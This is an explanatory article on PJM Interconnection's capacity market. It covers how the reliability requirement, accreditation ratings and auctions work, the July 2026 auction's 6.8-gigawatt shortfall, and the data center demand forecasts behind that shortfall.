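# The 6.8-gigawatt shortfall on the PJM power grid and the growth of AI data centers

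## How PJM buys capacity and sets its reliability target

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid and wholesale power markets in all or parts of 13 eastern and midwestern US states and Washington, D.C., an area with about 67 million people. It also holds auctions for capacity, which is a commitment to be able to supply power, or to cut demand, when the grid needs it. The July 2026 auction, which covered June 2028 through May 2029, closed 6,831 megawatts below the amount that PJM's reliability standard requires. PJM named large data centers as the main cause. The shortage is a forecast, and PJM wrote in its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) that it would have to run the grid with smaller reserves and more risk, but that blackouts would not necessarily follow.

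### Who runs the grid and who makes the rules

For most of the twentieth century, electric utilities built power plants only for their own customers. That left a good deal of equipment idle most of the time, and customers could pay high prices while a neighboring utility had cheaper power, as Josiah Neeley of the R Street Institute, a think tank, recounts in *Low-Energy Fridays* (2026). Utilities in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, the states PJM is named for, were early to share their power. According to FERC's *What is PJM and what does it do?*, PJM was a power pool for decades before it became, in 2002, the country's first fully functioning regional transmission organization, an independent nonprofit that operates the grid for many utilities.

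PJM owns no power plants or power lines. Utilities that join keep their lines but hand over operational control to PJM, which balances supply against demand at every moment. PJM also plans new transmission, but as it notes in *Planning for the Future*, the utilities build the lines and seek permits from state and local authorities. Because PJM can't add plants of its own when supply runs short, its main tool is the price it offers plant owners, and it needs federal approval to change the rules that set that price.

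The approval comes from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power sales and high-voltage transmission. Federal law requires FERC to ensure that wholesale rates are just and reasonable. FERC rules on the design of the capacity market but leaves the running of the auctions and the resulting prices to PJM, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PJM's Electric Capacity Market* (2025). State commissions regulate what privately owned utilities charge homes and businesses. In states that kept the older system of regulated utilities, they also oversee the utilities' plans for new power plants.

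A change to PJM's rules usually starts in its members' committees. Five groups (generation owners, other suppliers, transmission owners, electric distributors and end-use customers) each hold a fifth of the vote, and a proposal needs two-thirds to pass. PJM's ten-member board can then file it with FERC. State consumer advocates vote as end-use customers, but state utility commissions have no vote. Anyone who thinks an existing rule is unjust can complain directly to FERC, as has happened in several disputes over the shortage. In May 2026 PJM's chief executive, David Mills, wrote that the choices behind a new market design belong to states, FERC and consumers, and that PJM should not substitute its judgment for theirs, E&E News reported in *In pivotal move, PJM puts new power market designs on the table*.

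### Capacity, energy and accreditation

A megawatt measures how fast a plant can produce electricity, and a megawatt-hour measures how much it has produced. A 100-megawatt plant that runs at full output for one hour generates 100 megawatt-hours, which its owner sells in the energy market. Capacity is a plant's readiness to run. In *Capacity Market (RPM)*, PJM compares capacity to the parking spaces at a shopping mall, where the owner builds enough for the busiest day of the year and many stand empty the rest of the time.

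Capacity prices are in dollars per megawatt-day. At $300, one megawatt earns its owner $109,500 a year, however little the plant runs, but the owner owes a penalty if the plant fails to deliver in an emergency. The usual argument for paying for readiness as well as energy is the "missing money" problem. A plant that runs only on the hottest and coldest days sells too little energy to cover its fixed costs, so without other income nobody would build it or keep it open.

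PJM pays for only part of a plant's installed capacity, the most it can produce. For the 2028/2029 delivery year, PJM rated gas combustion turbines at 67%, so at that class rating the owner of a 100-megawatt turbine has 67 megawatts of accredited capacity to sell. Ratings differ widely by plant type and change from year to year, according to PJM's *Installed Reserve Margin (IRM), Forecast Pool Requirement (FPR)* (2026) and an August 2026 presentation with the same title by PJM's Patricio Rocha-Garrido.

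| Type of resource | 2027/2028 | 2028/2029 | 2029/2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Coal | 83% | 85% | 84% |
| Gas combined cycle | 74% | 78% | 75% |
| Gas combustion turbine | 61% | 67% | 59% |
| Four-hour storage | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Onshore wind | 41% | 34% | 37% |
| Solar that tracks the sun | 8% | 10% | 7% |

PJM calculates these percentages by simulating the grid with weather records going back to 1993 and plant performance since 2012, then looking at the hours in which supply falls short. A resource earns credit for what it adds in those hours. Plants that tend to fail together earn less. Many gas plants failed during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, and a gas shortage can stop a whole group of them at once. PJM first used this method in its July 2024 auction. Its market monitor, the independent company Monitoring Analytics, has objected that PJM introduced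 it before testing it fully.

The turbine's rating fell from 67% to 59% because expected shortages in PJM's simulations shifted toward winter, when gas turbines do worse. Winter accounts for about 60% of expected shortage days in 2028/2029 and about 78% a year later. Rocha-Garrido gives electric heating as one reason for the shift. Another is that data centers are multiplying so quickly that January demand outgrows that of the preceding summer.

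### From one day in ten years to a number of megawatts

PJM bases its reliability requirement on a power industry convention that a region should expect to run short of supply on no more than one day in ten years, or 0.1 days a year. The standard counts days with a shortage, regardless of how long or severe the shortage is. In PJM's simulation for 2028/2029, a system exactly at the standard averages 0.348 hours (about 21 minutes) of shortage and roughly 1,800 megawatt-hours of unmet demand a year.

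PJM next turns the standard into a reserve margin, the installed capacity it wants above the forecast peak. Its planners model the plants they expect to exist, then raise or lower peak demand until shortages occur on 0.1 days a year. *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* describes this procedure. Suppose 1,215 megawatts of installed capacity can serve a peak of 1,000 megawatts at that standard, a surplus of 21.5%. PJM subtracts 1.5 percentage points for the help it can expect from neighboring grids, which leaves a reserve margin of 20%, the real target for 2028/2029. The same calculation gave 19.1% for 2026/2027, and PJM (2025) shows each step.

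The last step converts installed megawatts into accredited ones, because those are what PJM buys:

*reliability requirement = forecast peak × (1 + reserve margin) × average accreditation factor*

With a forecast peak of 1,000 megawatts and a margin of 20%, the region needs 1,200 megawatts of installed capacity. If the average plant earns 80% accreditation, that equals 960 accredited megawatts. PJM multiplies 1.2 by 0.8 and calls the result, 0.96, the forecast pool requirement. The accredited total is smaller than the peak because it counts the 1,200 megawatts of equipment after a discount for the times when some of it will not work.

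PJM's actual factor for 2028/2029 is 0.9401. Multiplying the forecast peak of 165,954 megawatts by this factor gives a requirement of 156,013 accredited megawatts, according to PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026). Another 1,000 megawatts of data center demand at the time of the peak would therefore add about 940 accredited megawatts to the amount PJM tries to buy. Meeting that increase with gas combustion turbines, which are accredited at 67% of their capacity, would take about 1,400 megawatts of new turbines.

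Changes in accreditation have a limited effect on the overall balance because a lower average rating reduces both supply and the requirement. In February 2026 PJM tested this by applying the new margin and ratings while holding the peak forecast and installed capacity at their 2027/2028 levels, and the balance changed by one megawatt. The actual planning balance had worsened by 2,474 megawatts, which PJM attributed to a higher peak forecast and fewer plants. For 2029/2030 the two effects offset each other less fully, and the same test shows a loss of 474 megawatts out of a total deterioration of 1,277. These balances come from a planning model, and Rocha-Garrido warns against reading them as predictions of an auction's result.

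### How the auction works

The utilities and retail suppliers that sell power to end customers, known as load-serving entities, must secure enough capacity to cover their customers' demand plus a reserve. Some own plants or have contracts with plant owners. PJM buys the rest on their behalf in a yearly auction, formally called the Base Residual Auction.

Sellers offer accredited megawatts at the lowest price they will accept. They include owners of existing and planned power plants and companies that sign up customers for demand response, meaning payment for using less power when called on. PJM draws the demand curve itself, under rules that FERC has approved. The curve slopes downward, so PJM pays more per megawatt when capacity is scarce and less when there is plenty. PJM explained in a 2022 fact sheet that an earlier, vertical curve gave no value to capacity beyond the minimum, which made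 prices volatile and put off investors. The height of the curve depends on what a new power plant would cost. PJM takes 1.15 times that cost and subtracts 75% of what the plant would earn from energy and related services, but uses a fifth of the cost if that is higher.

Suppose that owners in the small region with a requirement of 960 megawatts offer 700 megawatts at $50 per megawatt-day, 200 at $120 and 100 at $200. The demand curve passes through $200 at 960 megawatts. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, takes 60 of the last 100 megawatts, and pays every accepted seller $200, including those who offered $50. Now suppose the most expensive plant closes before the auction. PJM buys all 900 remaining megawatts, and the price rises to the demand curve's price at 900 megawatts or to the temporary price cap, whichever is lower. The auction still sets a price and selects sellers, but PJM buys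 less capacity than it requires, as it did in the July 2026 auction.

A few large owners could push up the price of capacity by asking for too much, so PJM tests whether it could buy enough without its biggest suppliers. In July 2026 it could not, so PJM limited the prices that owners of existing plants could ask.

PJM's capacity auction sets one price for the whole region unless transmission limits keep power from reaching some areas. PJM divides its territory into zones and calculates how much capacity each could import in an emergency. If a zone needs to import more than its lines can carry, PJM has to accept more expensive offers from inside the zone, and the price there rises above the price elsewhere. In the July 2024 auction, most of the region paid $269.92 per megawatt-day, while part of Maryland paid $466.35 and parts of Virginia and North Carolina paid $444.26. For 2028/2029, PJM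 drew separate demand curves for 16 zones.

Some utilities stay out of the auction. Under the Fixed Resource Requirement, an investor-owned utility, cooperative or public power company may secure its own capacity and recover the cost through regulated rates. According to PJM's *Securing Resources Through the Fixed Resource Requirement* (2025), the utility must commit for at least five years, show every year that it has enough capacity for its demand plus a reserve, and pay a charge if it falls short. PJM subtracts these utilities' obligations from the amount it tries to buy. These utilities supplied 10,864 of the 149,182 accredited megawatts that PJM counted for 2028/2029. The group was much bigger until Dominion's zone, which includes much of Virginia, returned to the auction for 2025/2026.

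### Why the auctions run late

PJM normally holds the auction more than three years before the delivery year, so developers can win a commitment before building a plant, and planned plants can compete with existing ones. Recent auctions have had much shorter lead times. In 2023, PJM got FERC's permission to postpone several auctions while it rewrote the rules. PJM (2024) asked for another delay in October 2024, after the Sierra Club and others had urged FERC to hold back the 2026/2027 auction until new rules were ready. That auction took place in July 2025, eleven months before the delivery year began. The 2028/2029 auction took place about 23 months ahead, which is little time to build a new power plant.

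PJM aims to return to its three-year schedule in May 2027, with the auction for 2030/2031, according to its annual report for 2025. The auction for 2029/2030 is due in December 2026. State consumer advocates and the market monitor want PJM to delay that auction until it has removed data centers from the forecast, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*. Exelon, which owns several utilities in the region, has asked FERC to replace the long lead time with a "prompt" auction, held shortly before the delivery year, Howland wrote in *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes* (2026).

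After the main auction, PJM can buy more capacity in smaller incremental auctions before the delivery year starts, though it canceled some of them to catch up with its schedule. These auctions let sellers add projects that were not ready earlier, and they let PJM change the requirement if its forecast has changed, a point that a trade group for generators stressed in *Incremental Auctions* (2026).

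### From the auction price to a bill

Customers pay for capacity through the company that sells them power. PJM charges each of these companies, called load-serving entities, for its share of the region's requirement. A large customer's part of that share depends on how much power it used at peak hours in an earlier summer. For a business with a peak of about 1.53 megawatts, a worksheet from the retail supplier Dynegy multiplies the peak by 1.0254, mainly to account for forecast growth in the local zone, and by a forecast pool requirement of 0.938. The resulting obligation is 1.468 megawatts, which costs roughly $161,000 a year at $300 per megawatt-day. Because of the growth factor, the obligation can rise when other customers in the zone are expected to use more, even if this business's own use stays the same. The supplier either builds the cost into a fixed price or passes it through as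 a separate charge. Households seldom see a separate charge because their utility spreads capacity costs over its rates, under the supervision of a state commission, a city or a cooperative's board. The prices set in July 2024 reached bills in the summer of 2025. A change in the capacity price changes a retail bill by a smaller percentage, because capacity is only a fraction of wholesale costs and wholesale costs are only part of the bill, as the American Public Power Association (2026) pointed out after the July 2026 auction. Utilities are also not exposed to the auction price for the share of their supply that comes from plants they own or capacity they bought earlier under contract.

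## The July 2026 auction that fell 6.8 gigawatts short

PJM announced the results of its auction for 2028/2029 on July 14, 2026. It bought 138,317.8 accredited megawatts at $325 per megawatt-day, the price cap, and utilities that supply their own capacity committed another 10,863.8 megawatts. The total of 149,181.6 megawatts was 6,831.3 megawatts, or about 4.4%, below the requirement of 156,012.9. The capacity PJM bought costs $16.4 billion for the year at the auction price, and PJM estimated that buying enough to close the gap would have added $0.8 billion.

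### The gap in installed megawatts

PJM also gives the gap as 8,716 megawatts of installed capacity, which is the same shortage measured before accreditation. The average accreditation factor for 2028/2029 is about 78.3%, which is the forecast pool requirement of 0.9401 divided by 1.2. At that rate, the 149,182 accredited megawatts correspond to about 190,400 megawatts of installed capacity. The forecast peak is 165,954 megawatts, so the region would have a reserve margin of 14.7%. A 20% margin would take about 199,100 megawatts, roughly 8,700 more.

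At PJM's ratings for 2028/2029, filling the gap would take about 10,200 megawatts of new gas combustion turbines or 68,000 megawatts of new solar panels.

Some accounts give the reserve margin as 14.4%, which covers only the customers PJM buys for in the auction and leaves out the utilities that supply themselves. Both 14.4% and 14.7% are well below PJM's recent results, which ranged from 18.5% to 23.3% for the delivery years 2018/2019 through 2026/2027. PJM's target for 2021/2022 was also 14.7%, but PJM has since raised its estimate of the spare capacity needed to meet the one-day-in-ten-years standard and changed how it rates plants, so margins from different years are only roughly comparable.

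Installed and accredited capacity are easy to confuse. Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* treated the self-supplying utilities' 13,765.6 megawatts of installed capacity as accredited capacity and added it to the auction's accredited total. The sum, 152,083.4 megawatts, would imply a shortfall of only about 3,930 megawatts, although the same article correctly gives the shortfall as about 6,800.

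### The gap opened in December 2025

Most of the shortfall had already appeared in the previous auction, which PJM held in December 2025 for the 2027/2028 delivery year. That was the first time the region as a whole had missed its requirement since the auctions began in 2007. The July 2025 auction had barely met its requirement, with 146,244 accredited megawatts against 146,105. Over the next five months, the requirement rose by 6,295 megawatts, mainly because PJM raised its peak forecast by 5,250 megawatts, and supply did not grow.

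Supply would have dropped if PJM had not raised the rating of demand response from 69% to 92%. The new rating followed a rule that customers in these programs must be available at all hours of the year, and a new way of measuring their winter demand. The higher rating added about 1,850 accredited megawatts, even though the installed amount offered fell slightly.

PJM has published two figures for the December shortfall. Its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) gives 6,623 megawatts, which is the requirement of 152,400 minus the total supply of 145,777. Two months later, its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) gave 6,517 for the same auction and the same supply. The second figure is lower because it subtracts 106.5 megawatts of price responsive demand, a commitment by some customers to use less when wholesale prices rise. PJM treats this commitment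 as a reduction in what it needs to buy. Nobody offered any price responsive demand for 2028/2029, so the July 2026 shortfall needs no such adjustment. The shortfall grew by 315 megawatts from the lower December figure, or by 208 from the higher one.

| | December 2025 auction, for 2027/2028 | July 2026 auction, for 2028/2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak (MW) | 164,579 | 165,954 |
| Forecast pool requirement | 0.926 | 0.9401 |
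| Reliability requirement (accredited MW) | 152,400 | 156,013 |
| Bought in the auction (accredited MW) | 134,478 | 138,318 |
| Self-supplied (accredited MW) | 11,299 | 10,864 |
| Shortfall before price responsive demand (accredited MW) | 6,623 | 6,831 |
| Shortfall after price responsive demand (accredited MW) | 6,517 | 6,831 |
| Shortfall (installed MW) | 8,526 | 8,716 |
| New and expanded generation (accredited MW) | 774 | 525 |

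Sources also disagree on whether PJM has now fallen short twice or three times. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the July 2026 auction had failed "for a third straight time" to secure enough supply, and Energy Connects' *Pressure Mounts to Fix Key US Grid as Costs Hit New Highs* put the July 2025 shortage at about 200 megawatts. But S&P Global (2025) quoted PJM as finding a surplus of 139 megawatts. The parameters in PJM's *27/28 BRA Results* (Langbein, 2025) explain the difference. Self-supplying utilities owed 11,585 megawatts for 2026/2027 but committed 11,933. PJM had a surplus if their extra 348 megawatts count toward the region's total, but the auction on its own was about 209 megawatts short.

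PJM's rules require a special backstop auction after three regular auctions in a row finish more than one percentage point below the target reserve margin. The July 2025 auction finished only 0.2 points below, so the December 2025 auction was the first to count toward the three, and July 2026 was the second. PJM decided not to wait for a third and began planning an emergency purchase.

PJM's rules also required it to investigate the December result. In its February 2026 report, PJM named demand from data centers as the main cause. A very large customer can be ready to draw a gigawatt within 12 to 18 months, much less time than it takes to build a power plant. PJM had also lost about 54 gigawatts of older plants between 2011 and 2023. New gas plants replaced many of them while demand was flat, but the region still used up its surplus.

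High prices could do little to fix this in time. PJM estimated that a new plant due to start by June 2027 had probably applied to connect to the grid between 2015 and 2021, when capacity was much cheaper. Since 2020, developers have also canceled about 24 gigawatts of projects that already had signed connection agreements, including 13.5 gigawatts of gas. PJM concluded from such figures that equipment shortages and local permits now delay projects more than its own connection process does. PJM has an interest in that conclusion, and the long gap between application and operation also reflects the slow, one-at-a-time studies that PJM has since replaced. But the cancellations show that PJM's approval is not enough to get a plant built.

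### How much of the new requirement is new demand

The requirement rose by 3,613 megawatts between the two auctions. The forecast peak grew by 1,374.5 megawatts, which PJM attributed mostly to large loads. At the old forecast pool requirement of 0.926, that growth added 1,273 megawatts, or about 35% of the increase. Raising the pool requirement from 0.926 to 0.9401 added another 2,321 megawatts at the old peak, or 64%. The last 19 megawatts come from applying the increase in the pool requirement to the growth in the peak.

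PJM's target reserve margin stayed at 20%, and the pool requirement rose only because the average accreditation factor did, from 77.2% to about 78.3%. The 2,321-megawatt increase therefore doesn't mean that PJM needed more equipment to meet the same demand. Power Magazine reported that Stu Bresler, PJM's chief operating officer, attributed the higher ratings to plants' better performance in recent winter emergencies and a slightly lower load forecast.

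The higher ratings also raised measured supply. The same change would have added about 2,220 megawatts to the 145,777 megawatts that PJM secured in December, without any new plants, offsetting nearly all of the 2,321 megawatts. The remaining changes are about 1,290 megawatts of added requirement from the higher peak and about 1,180 megawatts of additional supply. This split is approximate because it uses averages, while PJM rates each plant separately. It still shows that the region added nearly enough capacity to keep up with one year's growth in the forecast, but made no progress on the gap that had opened in December.

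PJM's press release (2026) also puts the growth in peak demand at about 2,000 megawatts, a figure Utility Dive repeated. The release refers to the forecast for the capacity market, which apparently excludes the self-supplying utilities. Their obligation shrank between the two auctions by the equivalent of roughly 650 megawatts of peak demand, which accounts for the difference between 2,000 and 1,374.5 megawatts.

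Accreditation also explains why the price fell during a shortage. Regulators approved a cap of $256.75 per megawatt-day of installed capacity, which PJM converts to a cap on accredited capacity by dividing it by the rating of a reference gas plant. That rating rose from 77% to 79%, so the cap on accredited capacity fell from $333.44 to $325. The owner of such a plant earns the same per installed megawatt as before.

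Plant ratings will be lower in the next auction, in December 2026. The forecast peak for 2029/2030 is 5,963 megawatts higher than for 2028/2029, but the capacity requirement rises by only 2,699 megawatts, to 158,712, according to PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026). The requirement would have been about 161,600 megawatts if PJM had kept the 2028/2029 pool requirement. The lower ratings also reduce the accredited capacity that existing plants can sell, so the smaller increase will not make the target much easier to reach.

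### Where the supply came from

Only 524.7 accredited megawatts came from new power plants (317.1) and upgrades to existing ones (207.6), compared with 774 in the December auction and almost 2,700 in July 2025. Developers had little time to prepare projects because the three auctions took place within a single year. The added capacity covers less than half of the increase in the requirement caused by the higher peak forecast.

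The table includes capacity from the self-supplying utilities. Its totals are somewhat higher than those used to calculate the shortfall, partly because PJM counts paired summer and winter commitments separately in the table.

| Type of resource | 2027/2028 (accredited MW) | 2028/2029 (accredited MW) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 62,634 | 68,273 | +5,639 |
| Nuclear | 30,552 | 30,678 | +125 |
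| Coal | 29,766 | 26,825 | −2,941 |
| Demand response | 7,641 | 7,365 | −277 |
| Hydro | 6,002 | 6,034 | +32 |
| Oil | 3,588 | 3,656 | +68 |
| Wind | 3,526 | 3,413 | −114 |
| Solar | 1,465 | 2,116 | +651 |
| Batteries and hybrid plants | 205 | 478 | +273 |
| Other | 1,005 | 1,005 | 0 |
| Total | 146,385 | 149,843 | +3,458 |

Little of the 5,639-megawatt increase in gas capacity is new capacity. PJM told Power Magazine that about 2,800 megawatts came from higher ratings for existing plants and about 2,000 from coal plants that had switched to gas. Upgrades at gas plants contributed about 180. Most of the remaining 660 or so came from units that had stayed out of the previous auction.

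Coal capacity fell by 2,941 megawatts as plants retired or changed fuel. Coal and gas together gained about 2,700 megawatts, slightly less than gas plants gained from better ratings alone, so the region's fossil-fuel fleet did not physically grow. Similarly, sellers offered 3,447 more megawatts of accredited capacity than in December, but only 528 more megawatts of installed capacity.

PJM attributed the increase in solar to new and planned projects. Those projects cannot fully explain the increase in the auction, because solar gained more capacity than all new and expanded plants of every type combined. Solar's rating also improved, and some of the gain may belong to utilities outside the auction. Battery capacity more than doubled from a very small base.

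Customers offered less flexibility than before despite the high price, with demand response falling by 277 megawatts. For the first time, PJM let groups of small generators and flexible customers on local distribution networks compete, but none made an offer. Clara Summers, who directs a consumer campaign at the Citizens Utility Board in Illinois, told Utility Dive that the decline was concerning because demand response is cheap and quick to deploy.

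PJM turned down very little of what sellers offered. The price cap excluded 76.8 megawatts of year-round capacity, all from gas plants, compared with about 810 megawatts in December. PJM's simulation of the auction without a cap produced much higher prices but only those 76.8 additional megawatts. The simulation used the offers sellers had made, so it can't show whether a higher cap would have attracted other projects.

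Another 870 megawatts of wind capacity went unsold because it was available only in winter. PJM buys capacity for the whole year, so it accepts a winter-only offer only when it can pair that offer with summer-only capacity. It received 1,200 megawatts of winter offers and 330 of summer offers. The wind farms with unsold capacity will presumably still run in the winter of 2028/2029, when PJM expects most of its risk, but that capacity does not count toward the requirement.

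Plant owners offered nearly all the capacity they were required to offer. About 22,300 megawatts of installed capacity in the region were not offered, but 13,766 of those served the self-supplying utilities and 2,334 were committed to buyers outside PJM. Most of the rest had an approved exemption or would not be available for the full year. Owners failed to offer 279 installed megawatts that they had a duty to offer, down from 1,004 in December. PJM and the market monitor can refer such cases to FERC for investigation.

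### One price for every zone, and less room for imports

The shortage covers PJM's entire territory. The price cap held every zone, from northern Illinois to New Jersey, at $325, so the equal prices don't indicate, as they normally would, that transmission limits had no effect. In PJM's uncapped simulation, the price in northern Illinois was well above prices elsewhere. Power Magazine quoted Bresler as acknowledging that the price cap and floor keep local shortages from showing up in prices.

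PJM's results by zone show where capacity is located, which can be far from the customers it serves. The Mid-Atlantic area in the table covers New Jersey, Delaware, Washington, D.C., and much of Pennsylvania and Maryland.

| Area | Bought for 2027/2028 (accredited MW) | Bought for 2028/2029 (accredited MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic | 51,666 | 53,458 |
| Baltimore and Washington (part of the Mid-Atlantic) | 6,483 | 6,717 |
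| Dominion (Virginia and North Carolina) | 19,896 | 21,246 |
| ComEd (northern Illinois) | 19,549 | 20,919 |
| ATSI (mainly northern Ohio) | 7,604 | 7,519 |
| Duke Energy (Ohio and Kentucky) | 2,415 | 2,401 |
| Dayton (Ohio) | 929 | 973 |
| All of PJM, including other areas | 134,478 | 138,318 |

The Mid-Atlantic's limit on emergency imports dropped by 1,695 megawatts, or 56%, for 2028/2029, which implies a fall from about 3,000 megawatts to about 1,300. In its May 2026 planning parameters, PJM attributed the decline mainly to late transmission upgrades, most of them in Dominion's zone.

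In the previous auction, a delay to a planned 500-kilovolt line between Chanceford and Doubs had already reduced import capability by 425 megawatts in the Mid-Atlantic and 621 megawatts in the Baltimore and Washington area, according to Langbein.

Dominion's position is less clear. PJM listed the zone among those "significantly impacted" by the late upgrades, but its import limit in the planning parameters is only slightly lower than a year earlier. It may matter more that the limit is below what the zone needs. PJM warned that neither Dominion nor the Baltimore and Washington area could import enough capacity in certain emergencies, and data centers have grown fastest in Dominion's zone.

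The late upgrades did not cause the 6,831-megawatt shortfall, which PJM calculates for the whole region regardless of where the capacity is. But they could affect who bears the consequences. If Maryland ran short while Ohio had power to spare, a weaker connection would carry less of Ohio's surplus to Maryland.

For 2029/2030, a new line from the Peach Bottom area in Pennsylvania to Graceton in Maryland will help raise the import limit for Baltimore and Washington by 37%. The limit for ComEd, the northern Illinois zone, fell by nearly 60% for 2028/2029 after plant closures, higher demand and changes on neighboring grids, and will fall by another 68% for 2029/2030. PJM expects ComEd to join Dominion as a zone that cannot import enough power in some emergencies.

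### What being short means

News coverage often made the shortfall sound like a gap between the power people will need and the power they will get. Carrier Management described PJM as 6.8 gigawatts short of what it needs "to guarantee system reliability." Melvin and Sweeney (2026) described a "6,831-MW reliability gap" created by data centers, and News From The States quoted an advocate who said data centers' growth "is degrading grid reliability." PJM used milder language in its own statement, referring to "slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk" but not to certain failure to serve demand.

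PJM's description is closer to what the number measures. No amount of capacity guarantees reliability, and the standard allows for a shortage on one day in ten years. The plants and flexible customers committed for 2028/2029 exceed the forecast peak by about 24,500 installed megawatts. Supply would run out only if demand were very high while many plants had broken down, lacked fuel or were producing little. With 8,716 fewer megawatts in reserve than PJM wants, it would take fewer simultaneous problems to cause a shortage.

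PJM's statement refers to a "greater level of risk" but does not include an estimate of the increase, so the phrase could mean a shortage on two days in ten years or on ten. Separate models of blackout risk provide some estimates, but those models are disputed. Joseph Bowring, president of the market monitor, told Carrier Management that missing the target is "not an acceptable way to go forward." Moses Sutton, an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas, called the shortfall "manageable" in a note quoted by Power Magazine.

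The balance can also change before June 2028. After the December auction, Langbein said owners might postpone planned retirements and PJM expected to lower its peak forecast for 2027/2028. PJM can also buy more capacity in incremental auctions. But new plants that won commitments could open late, which would worsen the shortage. The biggest uncertainty is data center demand. Utilities lowered their forecasts of it in autumn 2026.

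## The data center forecast behind the shortfall, and its later reduction

The July 2026 shortfall depends on a January 2026 demand forecast, and much of the growth in that forecast comes from data centers that were still unfinished. In autumn 2026, utilities lowered their own forecasts for these data centers. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies then estimated that PJM's emergency purchase of capacity could shrink from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*.

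### How a data center enters the forecast

PJM starts with a statistical model that projects demand 20 years ahead. The model relates electricity use to weather, the economy, heating and cooling equipment, small-scale solar and electric vehicles (Mooney, *Inputs and Modeling*, 2026). These inputs would not show that a company plans to build a data center in central Ohio, so PJM asks utilities to report large changes in demand that the model may miss, and adds these "large-load adjustments" to the model's result. PJM relies on utilities for this information because it has no queue for large customers that want to connect, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026).

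PJM asks utilities for the information in July, and they reply in early September. The utilities present their requests to a PJM committee later that month. PJM reviews the requests in October and November and publishes the forecast in January.

Utilities need evidence that a project is real. For a single large site, PJM's guidelines call for a public announcement or regulatory filing, a letter of agreement or service contract with the customer, and an adjustment to the utility's own financial plans, according to a summary by the Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2026). PJM tightened the test for the January 2026 forecast, classing projects as "firm" if the customer had a service agreement or a construction commitment and "non-firm" otherwise. Only firm projects can affect the capacity auctions.

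*Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) describes how PJM then discounted the requests. Data centers rarely use all the power they request, so PJM counted 70% of the requested capacity unless the utility could justify another figure. It also assumed that a data center takes at least 36 months from opening to reach full demand. For most non-firm projects, PJM counted no demand before 2030. From 2030 on, it generally counted half the demand from non-firm projects, then reduced many of those figures again to fit national projections of data center growth.

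For example, if a 1,000-megawatt data center has signed a service agreement and opens in summer 2027, PJM would count 700 megawatts at full use. If demand rises evenly over 36 months, the site would add about 233 megawatts to the peak in summer 2028, 467 in 2029 and 700 in 2030. The 233 megawatts would raise the 2028/2029 reliability requirement by about 219 megawatts. Without a signed agreement, the same project would add nothing before 2030 and no more than 350 megawatts after that.

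PJM made exceptions for some of the biggest utilities. Dominion models its data centers' demand from their past use, and because its total did not exceed what customers had signed for, PJM treated all of it as firm. American Electric Power (AEP), which serves parts of Ohio and several other states, supplied records that persuaded PJM to accept a rate of use above 70%. PJM also accepted AEP's total for non-firm projects, because AEP had already cut it to less than half of what customers were asking for. These exceptions matter because Dominion and AEP are two of the four areas that account for 74% of the expected growth in PJM's annual electricity demand between 2026 and 2046, according to the research company Modo Energy. The other two are northern Illinois and the PPL zone in Pennsylvania.

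PJM turned down most requests to adjust its forecast for factories, including an electric vehicle battery plant in northern Illinois, because its model already includes industrial growth and adding them would have counted them twice. It adjusted the forecasts for 15 zones, and data centers were a factor in 14 of them, Power Magazine reported.

As a last check, PJM compared the total with projections from consultants and the press. It estimated that its region had about 40% of the country's data centers in 2025, and concluded that the evidence supported up to about 30 gigawatts of data center growth by 2030. The non-firm requests far exceeded what could fit under that total, so PJM cut them. It did not apply the same national limit to firm projects, the ones that count in the auctions.

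### The forecasts of January 2025 and January 2026

PJM used its January 2025 forecast for the December 2025 auction and its January 2026 forecast for the July auction. Utility Dive reported that soon after the December auction, Bresler warned that stricter vetting of large loads and a weaker economic outlook could make the new forecast significantly lower.

| Summer peak | January 2025 forecast (GW) | January 2026 forecast (GW) | Change (GW) |
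|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about 158.8 | about 156.3 | −2.5 |
| 2027 | 164.6 | about 160.6 | about −4 |
| 2028 | about 170.4 | 166.0 | −4.4 |

The changes for 2027 and 2028 come from PA Environment Digest (2026), and the change for 2026 comes from the R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*. The figures of 164.6 and 166.0 gigawatts are the peaks PJM used in its auctions, and the approximate figures are calculated from the published changes and growth. The R Street Institute assigns the 4.4-gigawatt cut to the 2027/2028 delivery year, which would put it a year earlier than in the table.

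As the table shows, the forecast peak rose by only 1.4 gigawatts from one auction to the next because PJM had switched forecasts in between. Within the January 2026 forecast, the peak grows by about 5.4 gigawatts between 2027 and 2028, but the downward revision offset most of that growth in the comparison between auctions.

The lower forecast also reduced the 2027/2028 shortfall that had emerged in December 2025, to about 2.6 gigawatts according to PA Environment Digest. That figure seems to come from subtracting the 4-gigawatt cut directly from the shortfall. Converting the cut to accredited capacity first would leave about 2.9 gigawatts. With either figure, the shortage looks smaller in 2027/2028 and grows faster the following year than the auction results suggest.

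The R Street Institute went further, writing that it was not unreasonable to expect a surplus by 2027. It credited PJM's new requirement that projects show some commitment, but PJM's breakdown of the forecast reduction only partly supports that. For summer 2026, changes in expected large loads lowered the forecast by 0.7%, a weaker economy by 0.5% and slower adoption of electric vehicles by 0.1%.

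PJM lowered its forecast only through 2032. For later years it raised the growth rate, with the ten-year figure going from 3.1% a year to 3.6%, which takes the summer peak to about 222 gigawatts in 2036. The January 2025 forecast took 15 years to reach 220 gigawatts, according to PJM's *Planning*. The revision therefore delayed some of the forecast demand instead of removing it, because projects without a firm commitment can still count from 2030 on.

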